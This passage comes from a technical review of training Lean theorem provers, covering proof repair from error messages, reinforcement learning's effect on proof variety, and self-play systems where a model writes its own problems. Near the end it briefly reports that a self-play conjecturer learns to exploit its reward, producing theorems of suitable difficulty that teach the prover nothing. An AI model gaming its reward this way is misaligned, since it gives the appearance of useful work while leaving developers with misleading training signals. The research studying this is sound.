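The arrow marks y as converted to a real number. A program added the message to the model's text, and the model continued its reasoning. That reasoning identified that `hy` was about the wrong kind of number and proposed converting it back. The new code was simpler. It used the original assumption, `h`, and Lean accepted it.

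The first proof had the right mathematical idea but expressed it incorrectly in Lean. If the second proof had also failed, the program could have returned the new error message for another attempt.

### Why correct proofs do not teach repair

Public collections of Lean proofs contain almost no failed attempts. Mathlib has the finished proofs but not their earlier drafts, and ordinary expert iteration discards every attempt that Lean rejects. Training data from these sources therefore includes few examples of an error followed by its correction.

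In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested how well models repair proofs without further training. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, and the 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 four more attempts at difficult MiniF2F problems that each model had already failed once.

| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen solved (of 167) | DeepSeek solved (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
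| Only an instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proof, and they often copied it. DeepSeek reproduced its earlier proof exactly in 61% of attempts and Qwen in 17%. When Li and Li instead showed them a failed proof of a different theorem, the copying almost disappeared and the scores recovered.

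Qwen did worse when shown its failed proof. Adding the error message helped it recover, much more than an error message from another problem did. But most of this recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, the previous version of the language. DeepSeek may have been at a disadvantage because the test used a newer version of Mathlib, which changed many of the names it had learned.

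Researchers therefore have to create repair examples. Lin and colleagues made theirs for Goedel-Prover-V2 by running the 671B DeepSeek prover on 144 GPUs. For reinforcement learning, they collected 50,000 failed attempts by their fine-tuned model, along with the error messages.

The researchers trained the model only on the first round of repair, treating each failed proof as a separate problem. They also tried training on exchanges with several rounds, but considered their methods too immature to use. In later rounds, the model therefore relies on what it learned from repairing first-round mistakes.

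### Goedel-Prover-V2's results

With up to two repairs per attempt, the 32B model's MiniF2F score at 32 attempts rose from 88.1% to 90.4%. The table shows how the benefit changed with the number of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | 32B with repair | Gain from repair | 8B with repair | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 2.3 | 86.7% | 2.1 |
| 64 | 91.4% | 1.6 | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| 128 | 91.9% | 1.4 | 87.4% | 0.9 |
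| 256 | 92.3% | 1.3 | 88.0% | 1.0 |
| 512 | 92.4% | 0.8 | 88.5% | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 92.6% | 0.8 | 89.3% | 1.4 |

The 32B model gained less from repair as fewer problems remained unsolved. On PutnamBench, where many more were unsolved, repair raised the number it solved from 43 to 57, with 32 attempts per problem.

Lin and colleagues then extended the context window from 40,000 to 128,000 tokens and allowed five repairs. The 32B model scored 92.7% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly more than the 92.2% it had reached with 8,192 attempts and no repair.

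In the same setting, removing the error messages from the prompt lowered the score substantially, and removing the model's earlier reasoning while keeping the failed proof lowered it slightly. The model had trained with error messages, so some of the larger drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the missing information.

They also tried repairing only the broken part of a proof. The tactic `extract_goal` isolated the unsolved claim, the prover worked on it separately, and a program put the new proof back in place. This improved MiniF2F scores by one to two points at a comparable budget.

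### Repair or more attempts?

Comparing an attempt that can include two repairs with a single proof overstates the benefit of repair, because repairs use additional tokens. Leang and colleagues found that on PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 generated about 18,400 tokens for its first proof, 21,600 for the first repair and 23,800 for the second. An attempt with all three rounds therefore requires about 3.5 times as many generated tokens as a single proof.

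At that rate, 32 attempts with repair take about as much compute as 111 without it. The 32B model scored 90.5% on MiniF2F with 128 ordinary attempts and 90.4% with 32 attempts plus repair. The 8B model's scores were similarly close, at 86.5% and 86.7%. Two rounds of repair therefore seem to have given little or no advantage on MiniF2F for the same compute.

The five-round result is much stronger. Those 32 attempts produced at most 192 proofs, while 256 ordinary attempts scored only 91.0%. 8,192 ordinary attempts would use the same compute only if each repaired attempt used as much as 256 single proofs, which is implausible even with long prompts.

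The 14 extra PutnamBench problems are harder to judge because Lin and colleagues report no score at about 111 ordinary attempts. Pythagoras-Prover gained 11 problems just by going from 32 to 64 attempts, so extra sampling might have produced much of the gain.

Leang and colleagues compared the two approaches using an estimate of attention cost, which grows faster than the number of tokens because each new token refers back to all the earlier ones. Generating a tokens after a prompt of m tokens costs

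```
m·a + a(a + 1)/2
```

By this measure, Goedel-Prover-V2's 184 attempts with repair come to slightly more than Pythagoras-Prover's 1,024 fresh attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems and Pythagoras-Prover solved 88. But the fresh attempts generated about 19.2 million tokens per problem, compared with at most 11.7 million for the attempts with repair. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of repair.

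Li and Li compared repair with fresh attempts on the same model. With a budget of 200,000 tokens per problem, counting prompts, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek. When they counted only generated tokens, the two methods were about even for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, but DeepSeek still did worse with repair. Each model was tested on only 11 problems, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

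### Leanabell-Prover-V2

*Leanabell-Prover-V2*, from July 2025, built repair into the model's reasoning. The model writes a proof partway through its response, a program inserts the result of Lean's check, and the model continues from there.

The researchers started with the 7B versions of Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They collected failed proofs, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct them and kept the corrections that Lean accepted. The resulting fine-tuning set had about 7,000 examples, roughly 4,000 of them repairs. The training loss excluded the tokens in Lean's messages, so the models learned to respond to the messages rather than generate them.

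Reinforcement learning then used 24 attempts per problem. Training collapsed with GRPO's usual method, which averages the loss over each response first and so gives each token in a long response less weight, but it remained stable when every token counted equally.

The table shows MiniF2F scores with 32 attempts. The "first proof" column ignores any repairs the trained model made.

| Starting model | Before training | First proof | One repair | Two repairs | Three repairs |
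|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 63.1% | 64.7% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Most of Kimina's improvement came from the first repair. Ordinary reinforcement learning had produced slightly better first proofs (65.5%), so training with feedback mainly taught the model to fix its mistakes. With 32 attempts and one repair each, or at most 64 proofs, the model trained with feedback also scored higher than the original model did with 128 attempts (67.2%).

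For DeepSeek, the first repair solved three more problems and later repairs solved no more. DeepSeek, the stronger model, also had less to train on. The researchers kept only the problems that each model solved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 1,700 for DeepSeek and 3,800 for Kimina.

They also tried rewarding other features of successful proofs. Kimina solved two more problems with a reward based on the number of tactics, one fewer with a reward based on the use of powerful tactics, and three fewer with a reward based on progress through the goals.

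### Breaking correct proofs on purpose

Collecting real failures requires running a prover many times. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, instead took 39,492 correct proofs and damaged them to make 260,125 broken ones:

- In about 60% of cases, they replaced a theorem with a related one that did not fit.
- In 24%, they swapped between one and three tactics for similar ones, such as `linarith` for `nlinarith`.
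- In the remaining 16%, they deleted one or more lines and had DeepSeek-V3 fill the gap, keeping the result only if it failed.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote an explanation of each error and a suggested fix. Other sources of errors worked less well. A language model asked to add an interesting mistake kept making the same few superficial changes. When given Kimina's real failures, the 8B Goedel model usually wrote a new proof instead of correcting the old one.

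They fine-tuned three models on this data and gave each model one chance to repair each of 1,835 broken proofs.

| Model | Before training | After training | Trained without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

The 32B Goedel model scored 26.8% without this training. Learning to write explanations lowered all three models' repair scores, but the explanations helped DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of proofs with those from the trained Qwen model and 4% with those from the original. The training data often taught Qwen to name the exact replacement, which helps explain the difference.

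The Goedel model's improvement came almost entirely from swapped theorems and tactics. Its success rate rose from 12.7% to 36.8% on swapped theorems and from 19.6% to 41.7% on swapped tactics, but fell from 20.0% to 18.5% on single lines written by DeepSeek-V3. These lines are probably more like a prover's real mistakes, since a language model wrote them while trying to complete the proof. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models prove more theorems from scratch.

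### Compile to Compress

*Compile to Compress* (April 2026) paired a prover's wrong and correct proofs of the same problem and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning that led from the wrong proof to the correct one. In a check of 200 examples from each of four training sets, at least 93% of the corrections in each set kept substantial parts of the failed proof.

The model receives only the latest failed proof, with each error message inserted at the line where the error occurred. In an early test with one attempt and one repair, the 7B Kimina model solved 284 of 477 problems with the messages placed this way and 246 with them at the end. Two independent attempts solved 277.

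After fine-tuning the prover, the researchers used expert iteration. The prover repeatedly tried to repair its latest failed proof until it succeeded or ran out of attempts, and its successful repairs became new training data. This exposed the prover to mistakes that appear only after an earlier repair attempt.

At test time, a search program chooses at random between starting again and repairing any earlier failure. Suppose that a fresh proof succeeds with probability p and a repair with probability r. The chance of solving the problem in n tries is

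```
fresh attempts only:  1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
random tree search:   1 − (1 − p)ᴴ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᴴ
```

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the expected number of fresh attempts. With 64 tries, H is about 4.7, so the program spends about 59 tries on repairs. Under these simplified assumptions, the search does better whenever r is larger than p, which is more likely on hard problems. The researchers also trained a value model to predict which failed proofs were worth repairing.

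The table shows results for the 32B Goedel model with 64 proofs per problem.

| Training and search | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 84.4% | 14.7% | 32 |
| Original model, random tree search | 84.0% | 25.6% | 46 |
| Fine-tuned on repairs, random tree search | 84.8% | 26.1% | 47 |
| After expert iteration, random tree search | 84.4% | 30.3% | 63 |
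| After expert iteration, search with value model | 86.9% | 34.4% | 63 |

On PutnamBench, nearly all of the improvement came from search and expert iteration, while the initial fine-tuning added one solved problem. Fine-tuning on ordinary correct proofs instead lowered the score to 28.

With 256 proofs per problem, the original model solved 41 PutnamBench problems using fresh attempts, and the final model solved 104 using random tree search. Each used about 980 million tokens, including prompts, so repair did much better here for the same number of tokens. On MiniF2F, random tree search used twice as many tokens to reach the same score.

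But the starting scores are unusually low. Lin and colleagues reported 89.8% on MiniF2F for the original model with 64 attempts, compared with 84.4% here. They used Lean 4.9 and this experiment used Lean 4.15, so some ordinary proofs may have failed because names changed between versions, and such errors are easy to repair. Still, the final model at its best solved 110 PutnamBench problems with 256 proofs each, which also beats the 86 that Lin and colleagues reported with up to 552.

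### Where repair stops helping

Later rounds of repair help less when the first has already fixed the simple mistakes. Leanabell's DeepSeek model gained nothing after the first round. Goedel-Prover-V2 benefited from up to five rounds, but with a context window three times as long. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped it slightly but made its prompts longer. *Compile to Compress* keeps prompts from growing by retaining only the latest proof and its errors.

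Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, made even smaller repairs. During proof search, their system sends a rejected tactic and its error message to a repair model, which can try again a limited number of times. This solved up to 32% more theorems than sampling alone with the same number of candidate tactics, but took longer to run.

The type of error also matters. *Compile to Compress* tracked how often the trained Goedel model fixed each kind on the hardest MiniF2F problems.

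| Lean's message | Share of errors | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 23.8% | 0.34% |
| `linarith` failed | 19.8% | 0.07% |
| `omega` failed | 10.9% | 0.12% |
| Unknown identifier | 1.9% | 1.38% |
| Type mismatch | 1.7% | 0.81% |
| Failed to synthesize | 1.3% | 4.04% |

The last message means that Lean could not infer a required property, such as that a set is finite. A small addition to the code often fixes this, and a wrong name may only need replacing. But the arithmetic tactics `linarith` and `omega` often fail because the claim does not follow from the available facts. The model then needs a different argument, which the error message does not supply. Leang and colleagues likewise report that when a first proof contained an early logical error, later repairs often kept it.

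Repair can change the whole argument, at least on easy problems. In one example, the trained Kimina model had to show that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20. Its failed proof used induction to show that powers of 4 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 12, but started from 4⁰, which is 1. Lean reported that the remaining goal was `False`. The model then used induction on the original claim instead, starting from 4 + 20 = 24, and Lean accepted the proof.

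On harder problems, combining repairs with fresh attempts gave the best results. Of the 38 MiniF2F problems that the original Goedel model failed to solve in 64 attempts, the trained model solved four with fresh attempts alone, five with repeated repair, and ten when the value model chose between repairing and starting afresh. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, fresh attempts solved 20 and repeated repair solved 16.

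## Does reinforcement learning find new proofs?

A prover that scores higher after reinforcement learning may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. That helps a user who wants a proof on the first attempt, but it helps much less if the user can run hundreds of attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a prover solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 0.1%. The table shows two ways training could change these rates.

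| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 70% |
| Common proofs become more likely | 60% | 0.01% | 30.0% | 53% |
| Rare proofs become more likely | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 99.7% |

The change in the middle row is called sharpening. It triples pass@1 but cuts the prover's chance of solving B within 512 attempts from 40% to 5%. The change in the last row barely affects pass@1, but the prover now almost always solves B within 512 attempts.

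Whether reinforcement learning has found a new proof depends on how many attempts the original model is allowed. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

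Other results outside Lean suggest that sharpening is common but not inevitable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model answered correctly only after training, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of tasks on which a model never fully succeeded in 128 attempts before training and always did after reinforcement learning in several stages.

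### Why GRPO neglects rare proofs

Lean suits this question because a lucky guess cannot pass as a proof. In one experiment, He and colleagues took the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before reinforcement learning and trained it with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 problems, with 32 attempts at each. Nearly all the problems came from Lean Workbook, and Wu and colleagues had already found proofs of them in a compute-heavy search. On 200 held-out problems, the trained model did clearly better with 1 to 16 attempts. Its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the original model was ahead at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts.

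A short calculation shows which proofs matter at large budgets. If training raises a problem's success rate p by a small fraction ε, pass@N rises by about

```
ε · N · p · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹
```

If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a small relative increase in p raises pass@N most when p = 1/N. With 512 attempts, raising p by 20% adds almost nothing for a problem that the prover solves half the time. It adds 1.0 percentage point for a problem solved once in 128 attempts and 6.7 points for one solved once in 512. To improve pass@512, training therefore has to raise the probability of proofs that appear only about once in 512 attempts.

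Ordinary GRPO seldom raised the probability of correct proofs that were unlikely under the original model. For 800 training problems, He et al. ranked the 32 attempts at each by their probability under that model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Those near the top of the ranking often had, but those at the bottom almost never had, a pattern the paper calls rank bias.

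The GRPO formula does not favour common proofs. Its clipping limit allows the same relative increase in probability for every correct proof, and a rare proof reaches that limit with a smaller absolute increase. He et al. suspect that the bias towards common proofs comes from the optimiser, the procedure that uses the objective to update the model's parameters, but they do not identify the mechanism.

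### A higher reward for unlikely proofs

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives common proofs a little less credit than rare ones. In a group of G attempts, attempt i earns

```
rᵢ = Rᵢ · ( 1 − β (G − rankᵢ) / G )
```

Here Rᵢ is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The most probable attempt has rank 0 and the least probable has rank G − 1. With β = 0.25 and G = 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable.

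If only those two attempts succeed, each gets an advantage of 3.87 under ordinary GRPO. With the new reward, the rare proof gets 4.40 and the common one 3.27.

The effect is stronger on easy problems. If 31 of the 32 attempts succeed, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most common correct proof earns a below-average reward and training makes it less likely. He and colleagues write that whether Lean accepts a proof still determines the direction of every update, but the formula does not guarantee this. Making the most common proofs less likely may even be useful. In their best run, the number of different proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling in the other runs.

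Making more updates with each batch of attempts also helps. The first update can push common correct proofs past the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so later updates mostly reinforce the rare ones. But each extra update takes about 70 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to write and check the batch's 512 proofs. Training became unstable with four updates per batch.

He and colleagues also reproduced rank bias in a small synthetic test with no language or mathematics. A simple network saw ten numbers and chose one of 128 actions. Each action had a hidden set of ten weights, and the choice earned a reward if the weighted sum of the numbers reached 1. After 200 steps of GRPO, the network did better at that threshold for every number of attempts. But when success required a sum of 5, which few actions could reach, its pass@32 had fallen almost to chance. The unlikeliness reward prevented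 this. Training gave no extra reward for sums above 1, so the test shows that lost variety hurts on problems harder than those GRPO was trained on, even though GRPO improved results on the training task itself.

### Results in Lean

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each method solved in 32 attempts. Each problem came up only once, so the model had not trained on it before attempting it.

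| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates | 8,065 |

The last four runs also penalized drift from the original model five times as strongly. On its own, the stronger penalty prevented the losses at large budgets but improved little on the original model. On the held-out problems, the unlikeliness reward raised scores substantially at large budgets and lowered them slightly at one and two attempts.

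He and colleagues then trained on 11,000 harder problems and compared the result with DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning model.

| Model | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 128 | Held-out problems, 32 | Held-out problems, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 49.2% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek's version | 49.2% | 51.2% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| With the unlikeliness reward | 48.8% | 50.6% | 84.3% | 88.8% |

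The new model leads only on the held-out problems with 128 attempts, by just two or three problems. DeepSeek's model used ordinary GRPO and shows no sign of the damage that He and colleagues found in their GRPO run. Xin and colleagues measured a 2.8-point benefit from reinforcement learning on MiniF2F even at 102,400 attempts. GRPO therefore does not always reduce the range of problems a prover can solve. The two groups used different training problems and learning rates, and no experiment shows which difference mattered.

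The unlikeliness reward lets the prover solve more problems within a few hundred attempts, at least on problems like those in its training set. But it can only reinforce a proof that has appeared among 32 attempts.

### Reliability or variety

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, studied this trade-off with the same starting model and experimental setup. They first defined an ideal model, which would write only proofs that Lean accepts and would keep their relative probabilities from the original model. This model would need only one attempt to solve any problem the original could solve, however rarely. It would also keep the variety of the original's correct proofs, so a prover could in principle be both reliable and varied.

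Training only approximates the target distribution, and the result depends on which errors it penalises most. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises invalid proofs but hardly penalises leaving out valid ones, so the model can do well by producing only a few reliable proofs. Minimising the forward KL divergence instead penalises omissions, which preserves variety but allows more invalid proofs.

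Kruszewski and colleagues' method has a setting, α, that ranges from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Low values gave the highest pass@256 of any method they tested, including the unlikeliness reward, and high values gave the highest pass@1. Averaging a trained model with its base model, as Lin and colleagues did for Goedel-Prover-V2, allows a similar trade-off without further training.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) reports a more extreme loss of variety. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning model solved 42 MiniF2F problems with 32 attempts and no more with 64. When Burton's prompts suggested different opening tactics, it solved 60. But 42 problems is 17%, and other groups measured about 50% for the same model, so something in Burton's setup probably held it back. Other provers routinely solved 15 of the 17 problems that the varied prompts added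 with 16 attempts.

### Further training of existing provers

In April 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou released *Leanabell-Prover*, the predecessor of the repair system Leanabell-Prover-V2. They tested how much further training could improve two finished 7B provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the first Goedel-Prover. They first fine-tuned both on a new collection of proofs, many written by other provers, and on examples in which Claude explained how to get from a failed proof to a correct one. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO.

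For that stage, they made 32 attempts at each candidate problem and kept those with 2 to 16 successes. The table shows MiniF2F scores.

| Model | 32 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, starting model | 48.2% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| After new fine-tuning | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, starting model | 57.6% | – | – |
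| After new fine-tuning | 58.2% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 60.7% | 61.1% |

Fine-tuning clearly did more than make the DeepSeek model more likely to produce proofs it could already find. Afterwards it solved more problems in 32 attempts than the 53.3% the starting model had solved in 3,200. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that models could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's outputs. Goedel-Prover gained much less from the new data, probably because it had already trained on a far larger collection.

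The evidence on reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Strong sharpening would have made its benefit shrink between 32 and 128 attempts, and the benefit did not shrink. But 128 attempts is a small number, and the original Goedel-Prover reached 62.7% with 3,200 attempts, which is higher than the best score here for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

The selection rule also excluded most of the problems that matter when the prover is allowed many attempts. A problem that it solves once in 512 attempts has only about a 0.2% chance of producing two successes in 32. Zhang and colleagues concluded that success counts were not enough for choosing problems and that the range of mathematical topics also mattered. They also noticed that the model's self-checking, which they had taught it with the Claude examples, weakened during reinforcement learning.

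### Rewards for individual steps

Ordinary GRPO gives every part of a failed proof the same negative advantage, even if the proof contains ten valid tactics and one mistake. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's error locations to score individual tactics. Every tactic in a correct proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and everything after it score −0.1.

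Training subtracts the group's success rate from this score and adds the result to the usual advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it largely determines what comes next.

If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. With the step rewards, the first token of each tactic gets 2.48 in the correct proof. In a failed proof, that token gets −0.88 before the error and −0.93 from the error onwards, so valid steps are penalized almost as much as invalid ones. If all four attempts fail, the step scores provide a weak signal, but there is no correct proof to reinforce.

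The table shows the results for STP, the 7B prover that Dong and Ma trained partly on problems written by a model.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| GRPO with step rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Same, with one penalty for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

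With step rewards, the model solved about three more MiniF2F problems than with GRPO, at both 32 and 64 attempts. On ProofNet, it solved two more at 32 attempts and the same number at 64. When the starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gain on MiniF2F was 1.0 point at 32 attempts and 0.4 at 64.

The method in the last row of the table ignores where the error occurred, yet it scores about as well on MiniF2F. Much of the MiniF2F gain may therefore come from putting extra weight on tactic names rather than from Lean's information about individual steps. Error locations seem to matter more on ProofNet, although the differences there are only one or two problems.

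Lean accepts valid steps even when they don't help prove the theorem. On a 2019 IMO problem about an unknown function, the trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation and then called `omega`, an integer arithmetic tactic that could not handle the problem. Only `omega` received the larger penalty, because Lean had accepted the pointless substitutions before it.

Training seems to have reduced the number of attempts needed to find proofs the model could already produce, rather than led it to new ones. The trained model's outputs became less varied than under ordinary GRPO, and Kim and Yun did not test more than 64 attempts. The original STP prover scores 61.7% with 3,200 attempts, so it could probably match the trained model's 59.2% with more sampling.

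### More attempts at failed problems

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, spent more compute on the problems that GRPO would otherwise discard. They made three changes:

- If every attempt in a group fails, the prover tries the problem again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
- If a later round succeeds, training makes several updates on that group instead of one.
- Lean's verdict alone decides whether an attempt's advantage is positive or negative, while rewards for short, unrepetitive proofs affect only its size.

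For a problem with a 1% success rate, 32 attempts have a 28% chance of producing a proof, and three rounds of 32 raise that to 62%. The last change deals with a side effect of combining rewards. Under ordinary GRPO, a correct but long-winded proof can score below the group's average, and training then discourages it. The unlikeliness reward can also discourage common proofs on easy problems, but that helps preserve variety. When Yan and colleagues simply added the length and repetition rewards to GRPO, the prover solved fewer problems on all three benchmarks.

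The 8B Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on 30,000 problems. In every run below except the GRPO run, 30% of the training problems were ones that the 671B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The GRPO run used 20% because GRPO worked best with that mixture.

| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 60 | 25 |
| GRPO | 84.8% | 61 | 27 |
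| New advantage rule only | 85.3% | 62 | 31 |
| Extra rounds only | 84.9% | 63 | 36 |
| Extra rounds and extra updates | 85.8% | 64 | 41 |
| All three changes | 86.2% | 65 | 46 |

The gains are largest on PutnamBench, where most problems remain unsolved. Extra rounds alone account for about half of the 21 additional solutions. This fits the argument about rare proofs, since extra rounds find successes that a single group would miss. GDEPO also used more attempts and updates than the GRPO run, so part of its lead may come from extra compute. A GRPO run with larger groups and the same total compute would have been a fairer comparison.

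Of these methods, GDEPO has the strongest evidence of extending what a model can prove, but Yan and colleagues did not test how the scores change with the number of attempts. Extra sampling can also produce large gains on PutnamBench, as it did for Pythagoras-Prover, so the original Goedel model might have found many of the 21 additional proofs with more attempts.

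## Provers that write their own training problems

Changing the reward or adding attempts helps only with problems that a prover can sometimes solve. Self-play is meant to help it reach harder ones. One model writes new problems, the same model or another tries to solve them, and both the writer and the solver are trained on the results, so the problems can get harder as the prover improves. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover also trained on machine-written problems, but the models that wrote them stayed fixed.

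Gains from this approach have also slowed, even though it could in principle continue indefinitely without new human-written problems. A long experiment from 2026 shows some of the reasons for the slowdown.

### STP

Dong and Ma released STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, in February 2025. They started with the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before its reinforcement learning and trained it in two roles, conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a new conjecture, which the prover then tries to prove. To teach the model to write conjectures, they fine-tuned it on pairs of theorems from the same Mathlib file whose proofs shared a lemma, giving it the earlier theorem and training it to write the later one.

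Each round of self-play then has four steps:

1. The conjecturer writes new theorems based on ones the prover has already proved. A program keeps no more of them than there are unproved statements in Lean Workbook, the main problem set.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new theorem and each unproved statement.
3. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements that it solved in fewer than half of its attempts.
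4. The conjecturer trains on those of its own theorems that the prover solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

The last step pushes the conjecturer towards theorems that are barely within the prover's reach. For example, the conjecturer started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and wrote the harder claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. It also turned the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 into the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, which is true but strange because the remainder is always 0.

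Difficulty alone was a poor measure of a theorem's usefulness, so Dong and Ma added more conditions. The proof of a new theorem had to use the lemma the conjecturer had received. They also applied an "elegancy" filter, which divided the length of a theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement and dropped the theorems in the lowest fifth, because a long statement with a short proof often only looks complicated.

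The new theorems also had to stay varied. In early experiments, most of them came to involve algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorems included number theory. To counter this, a program matched each unproved statement with the most similar new theorem, and theorems with more matches got more weight in the conjecturer's training.

### What STP gained

After 48 rounds and 51.3 billion generated tokens, STP had proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook. The previous best was 13.1%, according to the published version of Dong and Ma's paper. Both are cumulative solve rates, which count a statement as solved if any attempt since the start of training has proved it. The gap partly reflects different starting models, but STP also clearly outperformed expert iteration when both used the same starting model and number of attempts.

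A parallel experiment in Isabelle, another proof assistant, shows why. After the model had proved 11.4% of the translated problem set, it made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements and found 131 correct proofs, about one in 19,000, so expert iteration would have had almost no new proofs to train on. By contrast, the prover solved at least 47% of the conjecturer's theorems.

Training on proofs of the new theorems also helped on other problems. Dong and Ma retrained the final Lean model with and without these proofs. Including them raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts from 58.3% to 61.2% on MiniF2F (about seven more problems) and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet (about four more).

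It is uncertain how many of the Lean Workbook statements that STP had not proved are provable. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them and judged 13 unprovable, often because the translation or the original lacked a necessary assumption. If the sample is representative, about 53% of the whole set is provable, and STP had proved just over half of that. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the provable share of the whole set runs from 38.7% to 68.5%.

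### Adding a guide

In April 2026 a Stanford group that included Dong and Ma studied what happens when self-play runs for much longer. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that the conjecturer eventually learns to exploit its reward. It produces theorems of the right difficulty that teach the prover nothing useful. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role to judge the quality of each new problem:

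- The solver is the prover. It attempts both the target problems and the new ones.
- The conjecturer receives a target that the solver has never solved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it. STP's conjecturer starts from solved theorems instead.
- The guide compares the new theorem with the target and gives it a score.

The solver, conjecturer and guide all start as copies of the 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model. The solver and conjecturer then train separately, while the guide stays fixed. DeepSeek's training on Lean had left the model poor at following other instructions, and only 54.7% of the guide's first reviews had the right format. Fine-tuning on 2,048 example reviews by GPT-4.1 mini raised this to over 99%.

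### The conjecturer's reward

The conjecturer's reward for a theorem is the product of two factors:

```
R = R_solve × R_guide
```

The first factor, R_solve, measures difficulty. It equals 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, so harder theorems score higher. However, R_solve is 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in that round.

The second factor comes from three ratings by the guide. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The guide's score is

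```
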